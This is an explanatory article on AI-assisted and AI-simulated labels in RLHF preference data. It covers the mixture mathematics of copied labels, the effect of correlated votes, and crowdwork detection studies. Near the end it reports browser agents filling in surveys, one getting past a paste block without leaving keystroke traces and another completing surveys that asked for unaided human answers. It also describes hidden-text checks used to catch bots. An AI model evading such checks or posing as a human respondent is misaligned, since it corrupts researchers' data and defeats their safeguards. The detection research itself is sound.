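# AI-assisted and AI-simulated judgments in human preference data

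## How preference data is made and where a model can enter it

Preference data is a record of which answers people like better. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collect it because a computer has no answer key for checking many of the qualities they want, such as a kind tone or an explanation pitched at the right level. A preference dataset consists of prompts, candidate responses (the answers being compared) and preference labels (the raters' choices, rankings or scores). Raters are people whom a developer pays or asks to judge the answers. Training a chatbot on these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

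Language models have long been part of this process because they write most of the candidate responses. They can now influence the labels too, sometimes by the developer's design and sometimes without the developer's knowledge. Following a single prompt is the easiest way to see where they enter.

### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user types: "My sister lent me £400 and I can't pay her back this month. What should I tell her?"

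Developers take prompts like this from real users, from raters asked to write them, and from older datasets. The training of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, became the template for later chatbots. It used roughly 10,000 prompts from raters and 41,000 from OpenAI's customers, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training. OpenAI removed duplicates, limited how many prompts any one user could contribute, and filtered out personal information. The survey found no comparable account for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

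Next, a language model writes the candidates. A developer can run one model several times, or several versions of it, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The team behind Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023), an open preference dataset, set the "temperature" to 1.0, which leaves the model's own word probabilities as they are, and cut off the improbable words at the tail, keeping only the likeliest ones that together held 80% of the probability. For the question about the sister, say the model produces these two:

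- Answer A is a text message of three sentences, ready to send. It admits that the money will be late and proposes a date.
- Answer B has a heading about difficult conversations, five bullet points on honesty and timing, and a sympathetic closing line. It contains no message to send.

A rater reads two answers to a prompt and picks one. The developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write that such records often also include a time stamp, less reliably include an ID for the rater, and almost never include the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. They call the label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. These records also have no field for whether the rater had a chatbot open in another window.

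The developer then fits a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt with a response and returns one number. The link between those numbers and the rater's choice is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to this prompt. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it.

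Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives the recorded choices high probability. For each record, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The label for B would change the scores much more, moving them towards each other. A single pair provides very little information, and it is ambiguous because the rater may have chosen A for its usable message or because it is short. It takes many records to separate the two explanations, and if short answers and useful answers usually go together in the data, the reward model may give higher scores for the wrong quality.

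The usual reading of the formula assumes that A has a fixed chance of beating B and that individual raters vary around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through what happens when that assumption fails. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about stress among raters, but the arithmetic applies more generally. Averaging more labels reduces errors that are independent and centred on the stable preference, but it doesn't remove a lasting bias in one direction, even when each rater works alone. The reward model then learns that bias as part of what people want.

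In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting far from the model it started as. No rater needs to read these answers. The choice about the £400 therefore slightly influences replies to questions the rater never saw.

Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, uses the same labels to train the chatbot without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training. In the formula, r becomes the scaled logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the chatbot to its probability under the frozen copy.

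### What raters produce

The simplest kind of label is a choice between two answers. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, describes others. A rater can score one answer in isolation, such as four out of five, or compare two answers on a graded scale. The design of that scale affects the labels. A five-point scale with a tie in the middle lets raters call the answers about the same, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Ordinary users also supply labels when they press thumbs up or down, or when they choose between two replies that ChatGPT shows side by side.

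Rankings collect more comparisons in one task. Ordering four answers, for example, gives six pairwise comparisons. A Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences also describes partial rankings, for raters who are sure of their top three but unsure about the rest. Most of this detail is lost before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer, so a slight preference and a strong one are recorded identically.

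All of these are bounded responses, in which the rater picks from fixed options. In much current work, raters write free text instead. In a written critique, the rater might note that B is kind but doesn't give the user a message to send. In a demonstration, the rater writes the ideal reply from scratch, and the developer trains the chatbot to imitate it. A scoring rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt or one type of prompt. For example, a rubric might give three points for a message the user can send, two for proposing a date, and minus one for general advice that the user did not ask for. By that rubric, A earns five points and B loses one. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of new answers, most of which the person who set the criteria never sees.

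One job may combine several of these. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise in their own words what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies. Before the contractors see the conversations, OpenAI runs them through a language model that tries to remove personal details.

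### Open platforms and managed workforces

On online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, anyone who passes the sign-up checks can take small tasks from many clients, usually for a set fee per task. People who work this way are called crowdworkers. The client sees a crowdworker's ID number and track record, and has little control over how they do the task.

A managed workforce is more like employment, in that a vendor recruits the raters, trains them on the client's guidelines and checks their work. For *HelpSteer*, about 200 people in the United States worked from guidelines that defined every rating level and included worked examples. The vendor, Scale AI, had at least two people review each annotation and also ran automated checks. Filtering left 37,120 samples. Lambert describes a typical contract as worth around $500,000 and delivered in batches, with much of the early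 work thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. Labs normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later took them down.

Terms for these workers are used loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the heading "Crowd workers" for people who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. But Anthropic engages them through data work platforms, under procurement contracts that set standards for pay and wellbeing, which is closer to a managed workforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports figures from a risk report that Anthropic published in August: roughly 50,000 people had access to its human feedback platforms, and there were about 133 million exchanges between May 2025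 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted these people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate fixed answers.

A university researcher can post a task on an open platform and watch what crowdworkers do with it, but nobody outside a lab can easily do the same with its contractors, because their work is confidential. The two groups also have different incentives. Crowdworkers are paid per task, which rewards speed, and one who takes a shortcut risks little more than a rejected submission. Contractors face closer review, but they often have more prose to write, which is the part of the job that a chatbot does fastest.

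### Human signal

The human signal in a label is the part that would have been different if the rater's own judgment had been different. In the example, if the rater had thought B was better and everything else had stayed the same (the prompt, the two answers, the instructions and the software), a label that reflected the rater's judgment would have been B instead of A. If the label would still have been A, something else produced it, perhaps a default setting or a verdict the rater copied from a chatbot. Studies have to estimate the human signal indirectly because no one can observe the label that would have been recorded if the rater had held a different opinion.

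A preference label can come from a human without reflecting that person's judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place annotation responses on a spectrum from genuine preferences to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the matter but give one because they were asked. For example, a rater who has no preference between responses A and B might click A just to get to the next task. No model influenced that label, but it doesn't reflect a judgment either. An all-human dataset is therefore an imperfect baseline for measuring what models have displaced.

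### Five routes for a model

*Text submitted as human.* A worker has a chatbot do all or part of a task and submits the result as their own. This is AI assistance, whether or not the rules allow it. A rater might paste the question about the sister into a chatbot along with both answers, ask which is better, and click accordingly. This belongs to the same route even though the worker submits only a click. Another rater might pick A unaided and have the chatbot write the critique, so the choice still reflects the rater's judgment but most of the critique does not. The chatbot's role is usually hidden because the dataset credits a person. It can affect the judgment when a worker outsources a choice, and the options being compared when a worker outsources a prompt or a demonstration. Surveys and usage logs can help estimate how many workers do this.

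The model's role in producing the candidates is open and deliberate. It affects the rater's options but not the rater's judgment, though a rater who thinks the user should call their sister instead of texting her can't express that by choosing between A and B.

The developer's interface may show the rater a model's suggestion before the rater decides, such as a score or a note that response B does not answer the question. The developer and the rater both know about the suggestion, but people who later download the dataset know only if the documentation mentions it. The suggestion affects the rater's judgment, and how much the data still reflects human preferences depends on how readily raters overrule it.

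*The rater's acquired standards.* Someone who has read thousands of chatbot replies may come to feel that a good answer has a heading and bullet points, and may prefer a reply for that reason. Models can shape the rater's taste in this way even if none is running when the rater chooses. The developer can't see this influence, and the rater may well be unaware of it. The label still meets the definition of human signal, because it would change if the rater's opinion changed. Detecting the influence requires comparing people who have used chatbots a great deal with people who have not, or comparing the same people before and after heavy chatbot use.

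In full replacement, the developer asks a language model which answer is better and records its reply as the label. When the developer does this openly, the result is called AI feedback. *Decoding Alignment* notes that OpenAI reported mixing synthetic comparisons into GPT-4's reward-model data to discourage the model from inventing details absent from a text the user had supplied. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes an RLHF training set of 1.25 million prompts with reference answers, assembled without human annotators. In one variant, the simulated persona, the developer gives the model a description of a person and asks it to answer as that person would. If models also write the candidate answers, they replace people in that step too. People still influence the labels indirectly, through the instructions they write for the judging model and any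 human labels used to train it, but no person's opinion of the two answers is recorded.

A rater who copies every verdict from a chatbot and a developer who queries the same chatbot directly could end up with identical labels. The two datasets would differ only in their documentation, where one is described as "human" and the other as "AI". Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a choice, however the model was involved, so evidence is needed to determine how much of that choice still depends on a person.

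## What a share of model-made labels does to the learned reward, in theory

A few labels copied from a chatbot do little to a reward model. A larger share can make it prefer the answer that most people liked less, and how large the share has to be depends on how strongly the chatbot disagrees with them. Let ε (epsilon) be the share of labels that a chatbot decided, whether a rater pasted in the task or the developer queried the chatbot directly. The rate at which A beats B in the finished dataset is then a weighted average:

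p_observed = (1 − ε) · p_human + ε · p_model

Here p_human is the probability that a rater judging unaided prefers A, and p_model is the probability that the chatbot does.

### Where the order flips

Suppose that, of the two replies about the £400 loan, 45% of raters prefer A, the ready-made message, and 55% prefer B. A chatbot picks A 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels come from the chatbot, A wins 45.5% of the recorded comparisons and B stays ahead. If 33% do, A wins 59.9%, so the dataset favours A even though most raters prefer B.

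The order flips at ε = (0.50 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45), or about 11%. One label in nine is enough because the chatbot favours A much more strongly than people favour B. If the chatbot picked A only 55% of the time, a lean as slight as the human one, half of the labels would have to come from it. With the chatbot at 90%, a 1% share reverses only pairs in which between 49.6% and 50% of people preferred A. A 33% share reverses every pair in which between about 30% and 50% did.

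If a reward model fits this pair exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in scores for each rate p as r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The table compares raters who copy the chatbot with careless raters who choose at random.

| Share ε | A preferred, copied labels | r(A) − r(B) | A preferred, random labels | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | −0.20 | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| 1% | 45.5% | −0.18 | 45.1% | −0.20 |
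| 11.1% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 45.6% | −0.18 |
| 33% | 59.9% | +0.40 | 46.7% | −0.13 |
| 50% | 67.5% | +0.73 | 47.5% | −0.10 |

Chatbot labels and coin flips remove the same amount of human signal when they replace human labels. If a third of the labels came from either source (ε = 33%), a ten-point rise in people's support for A would raise the recorded rate by only 6.7 points. Chatbot labels can also shift the recorded rate toward the response the chatbot tends to choose, while coin flips favor neither response.

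These differences in reward look small, but the last step of training can enlarge them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use the same mixture formula for raters under stress, also describe the effect on the finished chatbot. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to write either answer. After training, it would write A 12% of the time if all the labels were human, 14% if 1% of them were copied, and 98% if 33% were copied.

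Real training falls short of that ideal, and one reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once, so a lean matters most when it follows a feature that recurs across prompts, such as brevity or bullet points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition. For a given prompt, optimisation makes a trait more common if, among the answers the starting model would already write, the trait tends to go with a high reward (strictly, with the exponential of the reward), and less common if it tends to go with a low one. The paper applies this to chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any measurable trait. The change is close to zero when the starting model shows the trait almost always or almost never, so a chatbot labeller's preference for bullet points would do most harm in a model that uses them some of the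 time.

### Random and systematic error

The standard assumption in research on noisy preference labels, as *ROPO* (2024) defines it, is that each label has the same fixed probability η of being wrong. Choosing at random on a share ε of the pairs reverses half of those labels on average, so η = ε/2. As long as η is below one half, the majority preference stays on the same side of 50%. But it takes more data to detect. With a third of the labels random, a developer needs about 2.2 times as many to detect the 45–55 split with the same confidence.

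*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested how much of this error reward learning tolerates. It drew 300,000 labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless verdict. Learning still followed the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit. But a similar share of copied labels is enough to reverse the ranking of the pair about the loan, so this kind of result doesn't show that reward learning tolerates AI assistance equally well.

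*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result that allows for one kind of rater bias, in which the error rate depends on whether the true winner is shown first or second. Training can still recover the right order of rewards if both error rates are below 50% and the developer uses a suitable "symmetric" loss function, in which the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to the same number. The usual logistic penalty lacks this property.

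In the loan example, the order flips at ε = 33% even though both error rates are below 50%. When a rater would have chosen B, the label is A about 30% of the time, and when a rater would have chosen A, the label is B about 3% of the time. Because the errors depend on what the answers contain, shuffling the answers' positions on the screen does not even them out. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. In the formal version of that example, every label that should have gone against the favourite is wrong, so the error rate in that direction is 100%, outside the range the proof allows.

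### Votes with a common source

A developer can collect several labels per pair and keep the majority verdict. With five raters who each independently prefer A with probability 0.45, A gets at least three votes 41% of the time. If two of the five pass the task to the same chatbot, and it always picks A, then A needs only one vote from the other three raters, which it gets with probability 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. If those two had chosen at random instead, A's chance of winning would have risen only to 44%.

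Most of that jump comes from the chatbot's preference for A rather than from two raters sharing it. If the chatbot picks A 90% of the time, A wins the majority vote 76% of the time when both raters submit the same reply, and 75% when each gets an independent reply. Sharing a chatbot mainly makes agreement among raters weaker evidence. With five unaided raters, at least four choose A 13% of the time. That rises to 43% when two of them copy a chatbot that always picks A. A developer who keeps only pairs with strong agreement would therefore keep more pairs labeled A.

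Hiring more raters does not help either. Among 101 unaided raters, A wins a majority only about 16% of the time, because the share choosing A is usually closer to the true 45% in a larger sample. If 40 of the 101 copy the chatbot that always picks A, A wins almost every time.

Statisticians measure the loss of independent evidence with the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the correlation between their labels. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would carry as much information. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. In their model, the correlation makes the average label less precise but does not change its expected value. Nobody has measured this correlation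 among RLHF raters.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten open-weight language models judging preference pairs. Even when all ten agreed, they provided no more evidence than 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted its verdict with redundant votes from weaker models. Raters who copy from different chatbots therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters.

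This also weakens a common check on raters, their agreement with one another. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, took 10,461 preference comparisons and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, including up to 20% who always submitted a language model's label. Standard agreement-based methods worked well when few raters copied a model and much worse as the share grew. In some mixtures, these methods ranked honest raters below cheaters more often than not. The researchers assumed the original raters were honest, though some of them may also have used a chatbot.

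### When the share varies

The formula uses one ε for the whole dataset, but in practice a rater may judge short chats unaided and give the long technical comparisons to a chatbot. Suppose that ε averages 10%, just below the point at which the loan pair flips, and that every pair has the same 45% and 90% preference rates. If the copied labels are spread evenly, A wins 49.5% of the comparisons and B keeps a narrow majority in every pair. If ε is instead 34% on the most tedious quarter of the pairs and 2% on the rest, the average is still 10%, but A wins 60.3% of the comparisons in the tedious quarter. The reward model may then learn human preferences about short chats and the chatbot's preferences about long technical answers, and an average ε for the whole dataset would not show the difference.

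A second reason hard pairs are more exposed is that people often split almost evenly on them, so a few copied labels can change the result. If 48% of people prefer A and a chatbot picks A 90% of the time, the majority flips to A at ε = 4.8%. If only 20% of people prefer A, it flips at ε = 43%. Random errors are also more common on hard pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates human raters by setting the chance of a correct label at σ(β·Δr), where Δr is the true gap in reward and β is the rater's reliability. As the gap shrinks, that chance falls toward 50% but not below it, so these errors don't reverse the majority preference as copied labels can.

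Concentration does not distort the recorded preference rate on questions where the chatbot and people prefer A at the same rate. If both prefer A 70% of the time, the recorded rate is 70% at any ε, although the labels carry less information from people.

The formula also assumes that raters who copy have the same tastes as those who don't. Suppose the third of raters who use a chatbot would have preferred A 60% of the time on their own, and the others prefer it 37.5% of the time. The average is still 45%, but the chatbot's labels replace those of the raters who were more likely to agree with it, so A's recorded rate is 55% instead of 60%.

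A last assumption is that the chatbot's preferences are stable. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, a chatbot that favours whichever comes first acts like a careless rater. If raters use several chatbots, p_model is their average weighted by use, and opposite preferences partly cancel. An update to a popular chatbot during data collection could change both p_model and ε from one batch to the next.

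None of these quantities can be determined from the labels alone. A recorded rate of 59.9% could come from a third of raters copying a chatbot or from an all-human pool in which 59.9% prefer A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ in their preferences, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the underlying mix, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Letting reliability vary by item makes this harder. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own probability of conveying the true preference, which leaves the model with enough free parameters to fit any set of labels. It can recover the rewards only by assuming that most comparisons are reliable. An analyst who estimated ε from experiments or surveys, and p_model from the chatbot itself, could solve the formula for p_human, which is the starting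 point for statistical corrections.

### Repeated training on selected outputs

Developers also train new models on answers that earlier models wrote and people selected, which lets a bias build up over several rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model writes K answers, a user picks one by the Bradley-Terry rule, and the next model trains only on the picks. It proves that the expected reward (in exponential form) rises every round until it reaches the highest level available to the first model, and that variation in reward disappears. The proof assumes a fixed, bounded reward and a new model that reproduces the selected data exactly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a mixture like the one with ε, in which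 a fixed share of the picks follows a second reward function. That function was meant to represent malicious users, but the mathematics applies equally to copied verdicts. If the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs, users' expected reward still rises to its maximum. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee fails, and mixing in real data does not restore it.

Later proofs drop the assumption of a single, fixed preference. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows for raters who differ and make errors, and finds that without fixed reference data, a small change in the reward can change where the loop ends up. When users choose among a small number of candidates, K, its proof of stability needs reference data to exceed (K − 1)/K of the training mix, which is more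 than half even with two candidates. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that two competing preferences need not cause collapse. If each preference governs a fixed share of the picks and gives little reward to the other's favourites, the model settles near a mixture in those proportions. Under those conditions, if a chatbot decided a tenth of the picks, roughly a tenth of the output would match its preference. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection can make a model fit its users' preferences less well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough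 initial advantage takes over completely and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same end point wherever they began.

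## Experiments that detect AI use within a single task

Crowdworkers rarely disclose that a chatbot did their task, so researchers have to infer ε from the finished text or from how the worker entered it. The first estimate dates from June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of the summaries came from a language model.

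### Medical abstracts on Mechanical Turk

Workers earned one dollar for condensing an abstract of about 2,000 characters into roughly 100 words, which the researchers expected to take four minutes. The researchers chose this task because people find it laborious and ChatGPT does it easily, so the estimate applies to work that people may be tempted to use AI for. Two of the researchers had used the same 16 abstracts in a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost in retelling, so they also had human answers from before ChatGPT.

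The estimate took four steps:

1. The team assembled examples of both kinds of text. The human examples were the abstracts themselves and 128 summaries from 2019. For the other kind, ChatGPT wrote 320 summaries from the workers' instructions.
2. They trained a classifier, a small language model that reads a summary and returns the probability that a chatbot wrote it. On summaries held back from training it was right 99% of the time, or 97% when the underlying abstracts were new to it as well.
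3. They ran the classifier on the 46 new summaries. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 21 (46%), and counting only those above 98% gave 15 (33%).
4. They checked the stricter count against keystroke records. A script on the task page had logged what workers typed, copied and pasted.

The classifier never used the keystrokes, so they can serve as a check on it. Workers wrote only five of the 46 summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because some workers pasted sentences from the abstract and rearranged them. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 cases the overlap was under 10%, so most of the text probably came from somewhere else, and the classifier flagged ten of those as AI-generated.

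Both checks gave the expected results, but they are small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get five out of five right about one time in twenty. The overlap test also can't distinguish a ChatGPT user from someone who drafted a summary in a word processor and pasted it in. Because there are few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 20% to 45% for the stricter count and from 31% to 61% for the looser one.

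### Requests and obstacles

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues moved the task to Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers, for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They first repeated the measurement without giving workers any instructions about AI. In the version published in 2025, the classifier flagged 33.3% of 161 summaries, and two statistical adjustments put the share at about 35%.

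Keystrokes again provided a check. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries in which workers had copied and pasted, and 9% of those in which they had not. Unless some workers retyped a chatbot's answer by hand, that 9% is a false positive rate, the share of unaided texts that the detector wrongly flags. The usual correction for such errors is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

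In testing, this classifier's sensitivity, the share of AI-assisted texts it catches, was about 97%. The researchers took their error rates from the training data. Using a false positive rate of 9% instead gives an estimated true share of about 28%, close to the 28.5% flagged by GPTZero, a commercial detector, so around 30% is a reasonable estimate.

The second experiment tested countermeasures by randomly assigning 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three kinds of request with three levels of obstacle. The indirect request was for the best human responses possible, in the worker's own words. The direct request was not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and it came with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. One obstacle was showing the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text, and the other was disabling copying and pasting. The table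 gives the classifier's estimates of AI use.

| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut estimated use by a little over 40%. Assignment was random, so the countermeasures probably caused the drop. About one worker in six still used a model. The indirect request had no detectable effect of its own. Each cell had only about 80 workers, so small differences between cells mean little. The image obstacle has also become less effective, since ChatGPT gained the ability to read images two months later.

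A direct request not to use AI, on its own, lowered the share of workers who later admitted using it from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request may have reduced workers' candor more than their AI use. A stricter test supports that suspicion. The researchers identified 31 workers who had either finished faster than a very quick reader and typist could, or pasted in text with the trailing blank lines that ChatGPT's web page sometimes added. Only 11 of the 31 admitted using AI, even though the survey promised that an honest answer would not affect their pay.

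The AI-assisted summaries scored higher on the study's main measure, keeping 40.1% of the key terms that identified each trial's participants, treatment and outcome, against 31.2% for summaries that the classifier labelled human. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared wording between summaries of the same abstract, against 27.1% for the human-labelled ones. A developer who pays fifty people to demonstrate a good answer would therefore get less variety than fifty independent answers would give if many of them used AI.

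According to the 2025 version, asking workers directly not to use AI also reduced the retention of key terms by 5.8%. The drop was similar among summaries that the classifier labelled human, so the loss of the chatbot's better work doesn't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that workers became wary of copying phrases from the abstract. Since the measure depends on exact terms, a worker who paraphrased well would also score lower.

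### Copying, pasting and typing

Later experiments relied less on classifiers and more on behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 about delivery drones that might film them, using multiple-choice and written questions. Each of the five groups had about 50 people. Prolific participants took a five-minute survey, a ten-minute survey, or a five-minute survey that opened by asking them not to use AI. Mechanical Turk participants took the plain five-minute survey or one with copying and pasting disabled.

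The researchers flagged participants who copied text out of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted at the end to using AI. Requiring a pattern matters because 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once where the page allowed it, many for innocent reasons. By these rules, 8% of people who took the basic survey on Prolific had used AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

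The second figure, 84%, is not a reliable estimate of how many ordinary crowdworkers use chatbots. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, and none on Prolific did, so a few operators may have been running many accounts. The researchers also had no independent record of who had used a chatbot.

Doubling the survey's length did not increase AI use on Prolific (2%). When participants were asked not to use AI, 0 of 50 were flagged, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and the difference from 8% was not statistically significant. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered the estimate to at least 27.5%. Without paste events, the researchers had to judge those responses by hand, so the two Mechanical Turk figures are not strictly comparable. The answers also got worse, with 29% of participants writing "yes" or "no"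 to open questions or giving replies such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

Of the flagged participants, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin suggest that these participants had a chatbot write their prose but carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. A rater who worked that way would submit a chatbot's critique with a nearly random preference label, rather than one copied from the chatbot.

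Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe a similar episode in their own laboratory. In a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. For the main study, the team blocked both actions and added bot checks, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. A question in white text on a white background, invisible to people but readable by software, caught 1.6%. Only two of those 16 participants also scored low on an automated bot check, so the methods mostly caught different people. The fall from 45% to 4.7% is weak evidence of blocking's effect because the team changed several things at once.

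*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these keystroke studies. The researchers embedded a script in three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025 to flag people who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer needed. They then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final response to see whether that person could have typed it. About 9% could not have, despite measures to deter cheating. This group outscored the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations and was more than twice as likely to share a location with someone else in the study. The count includes any outsourced answer, so some of these participants may have had another person do the task.

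Asher and colleagues also simulated how AI assistance would distort research results. In their central estimate, which Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrinks to 0.36 when 10% of participants are assisted. This matches the factor of 1 − ε in the mixture formula, which assumes that the treatment has no effect on assisted participants. Because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, a study comparing two groups would need about 120 people in each instead of 100. In some cases the simulated increase in sample size was as high as 30%, perhaps because the assisted participants' unusual scores also widened the spread. Sehgal and colleagues also cite another simulation in which 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

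Keystroke evidence also depends on the tools that workers use. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three browser agents (programs that operate web pages autonomously) on the drone survey. Gemini's agent refused every time. Perplexity's agent produced paste events that the existing rules could catch. Claude's agent entered text without producing any typing or paste events, and so got past the block on pasting. A response with text and mouse activity but no keystrokes is suspicious, but an agent that imitated typing would not leave this sign. When the survey included an explicit request for unaided human answers, Claude's agent refused in all 30 trials, while Perplexity's completed seven.

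### When few submissions are assisted

The rate of AI use in a long writing task is a poor guide to the rate in other tasks. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use near one third in text-heavy crowd work and describes how the risk varies with the type of study. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in about 1% of submissions across a platform. At that rate, a detector that works well on medical summaries would mostly flag people who had not used AI.

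Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, the detector flags 90 of those 100 submissions. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 unaided submissions. Of the 585 flagged submissions, 90 are AI-assisted, or about 15%.

| True share assisted | Share flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
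| 33% | 33.1% | 90% |

If the true share of AI use is one third, the missed cases and false alarms happen to cancel, so the share flagged is almost exactly right. If the true share is 1%, the share flagged is nearly six times too high. A client who rejected every flagged submission would then reject five or six honest workers for each one who had used a chatbot, which is a serious error where contractors can lose their jobs over a flag.

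The correction formula can fix the estimate of overall AI use but not the flags on individual submissions, and it needs a very accurate estimate of the detector's false positive rate. If the detector flags 5.85% of submissions and its false positive rate is 5%, the corrected share is 1%. If the false positive rate is instead 4%, the corrected share is 2.2%, and if it is 6%, the corrected share is negative. Measuring a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 submissions known to be unaided, and the first Mechanical Turk study had five.

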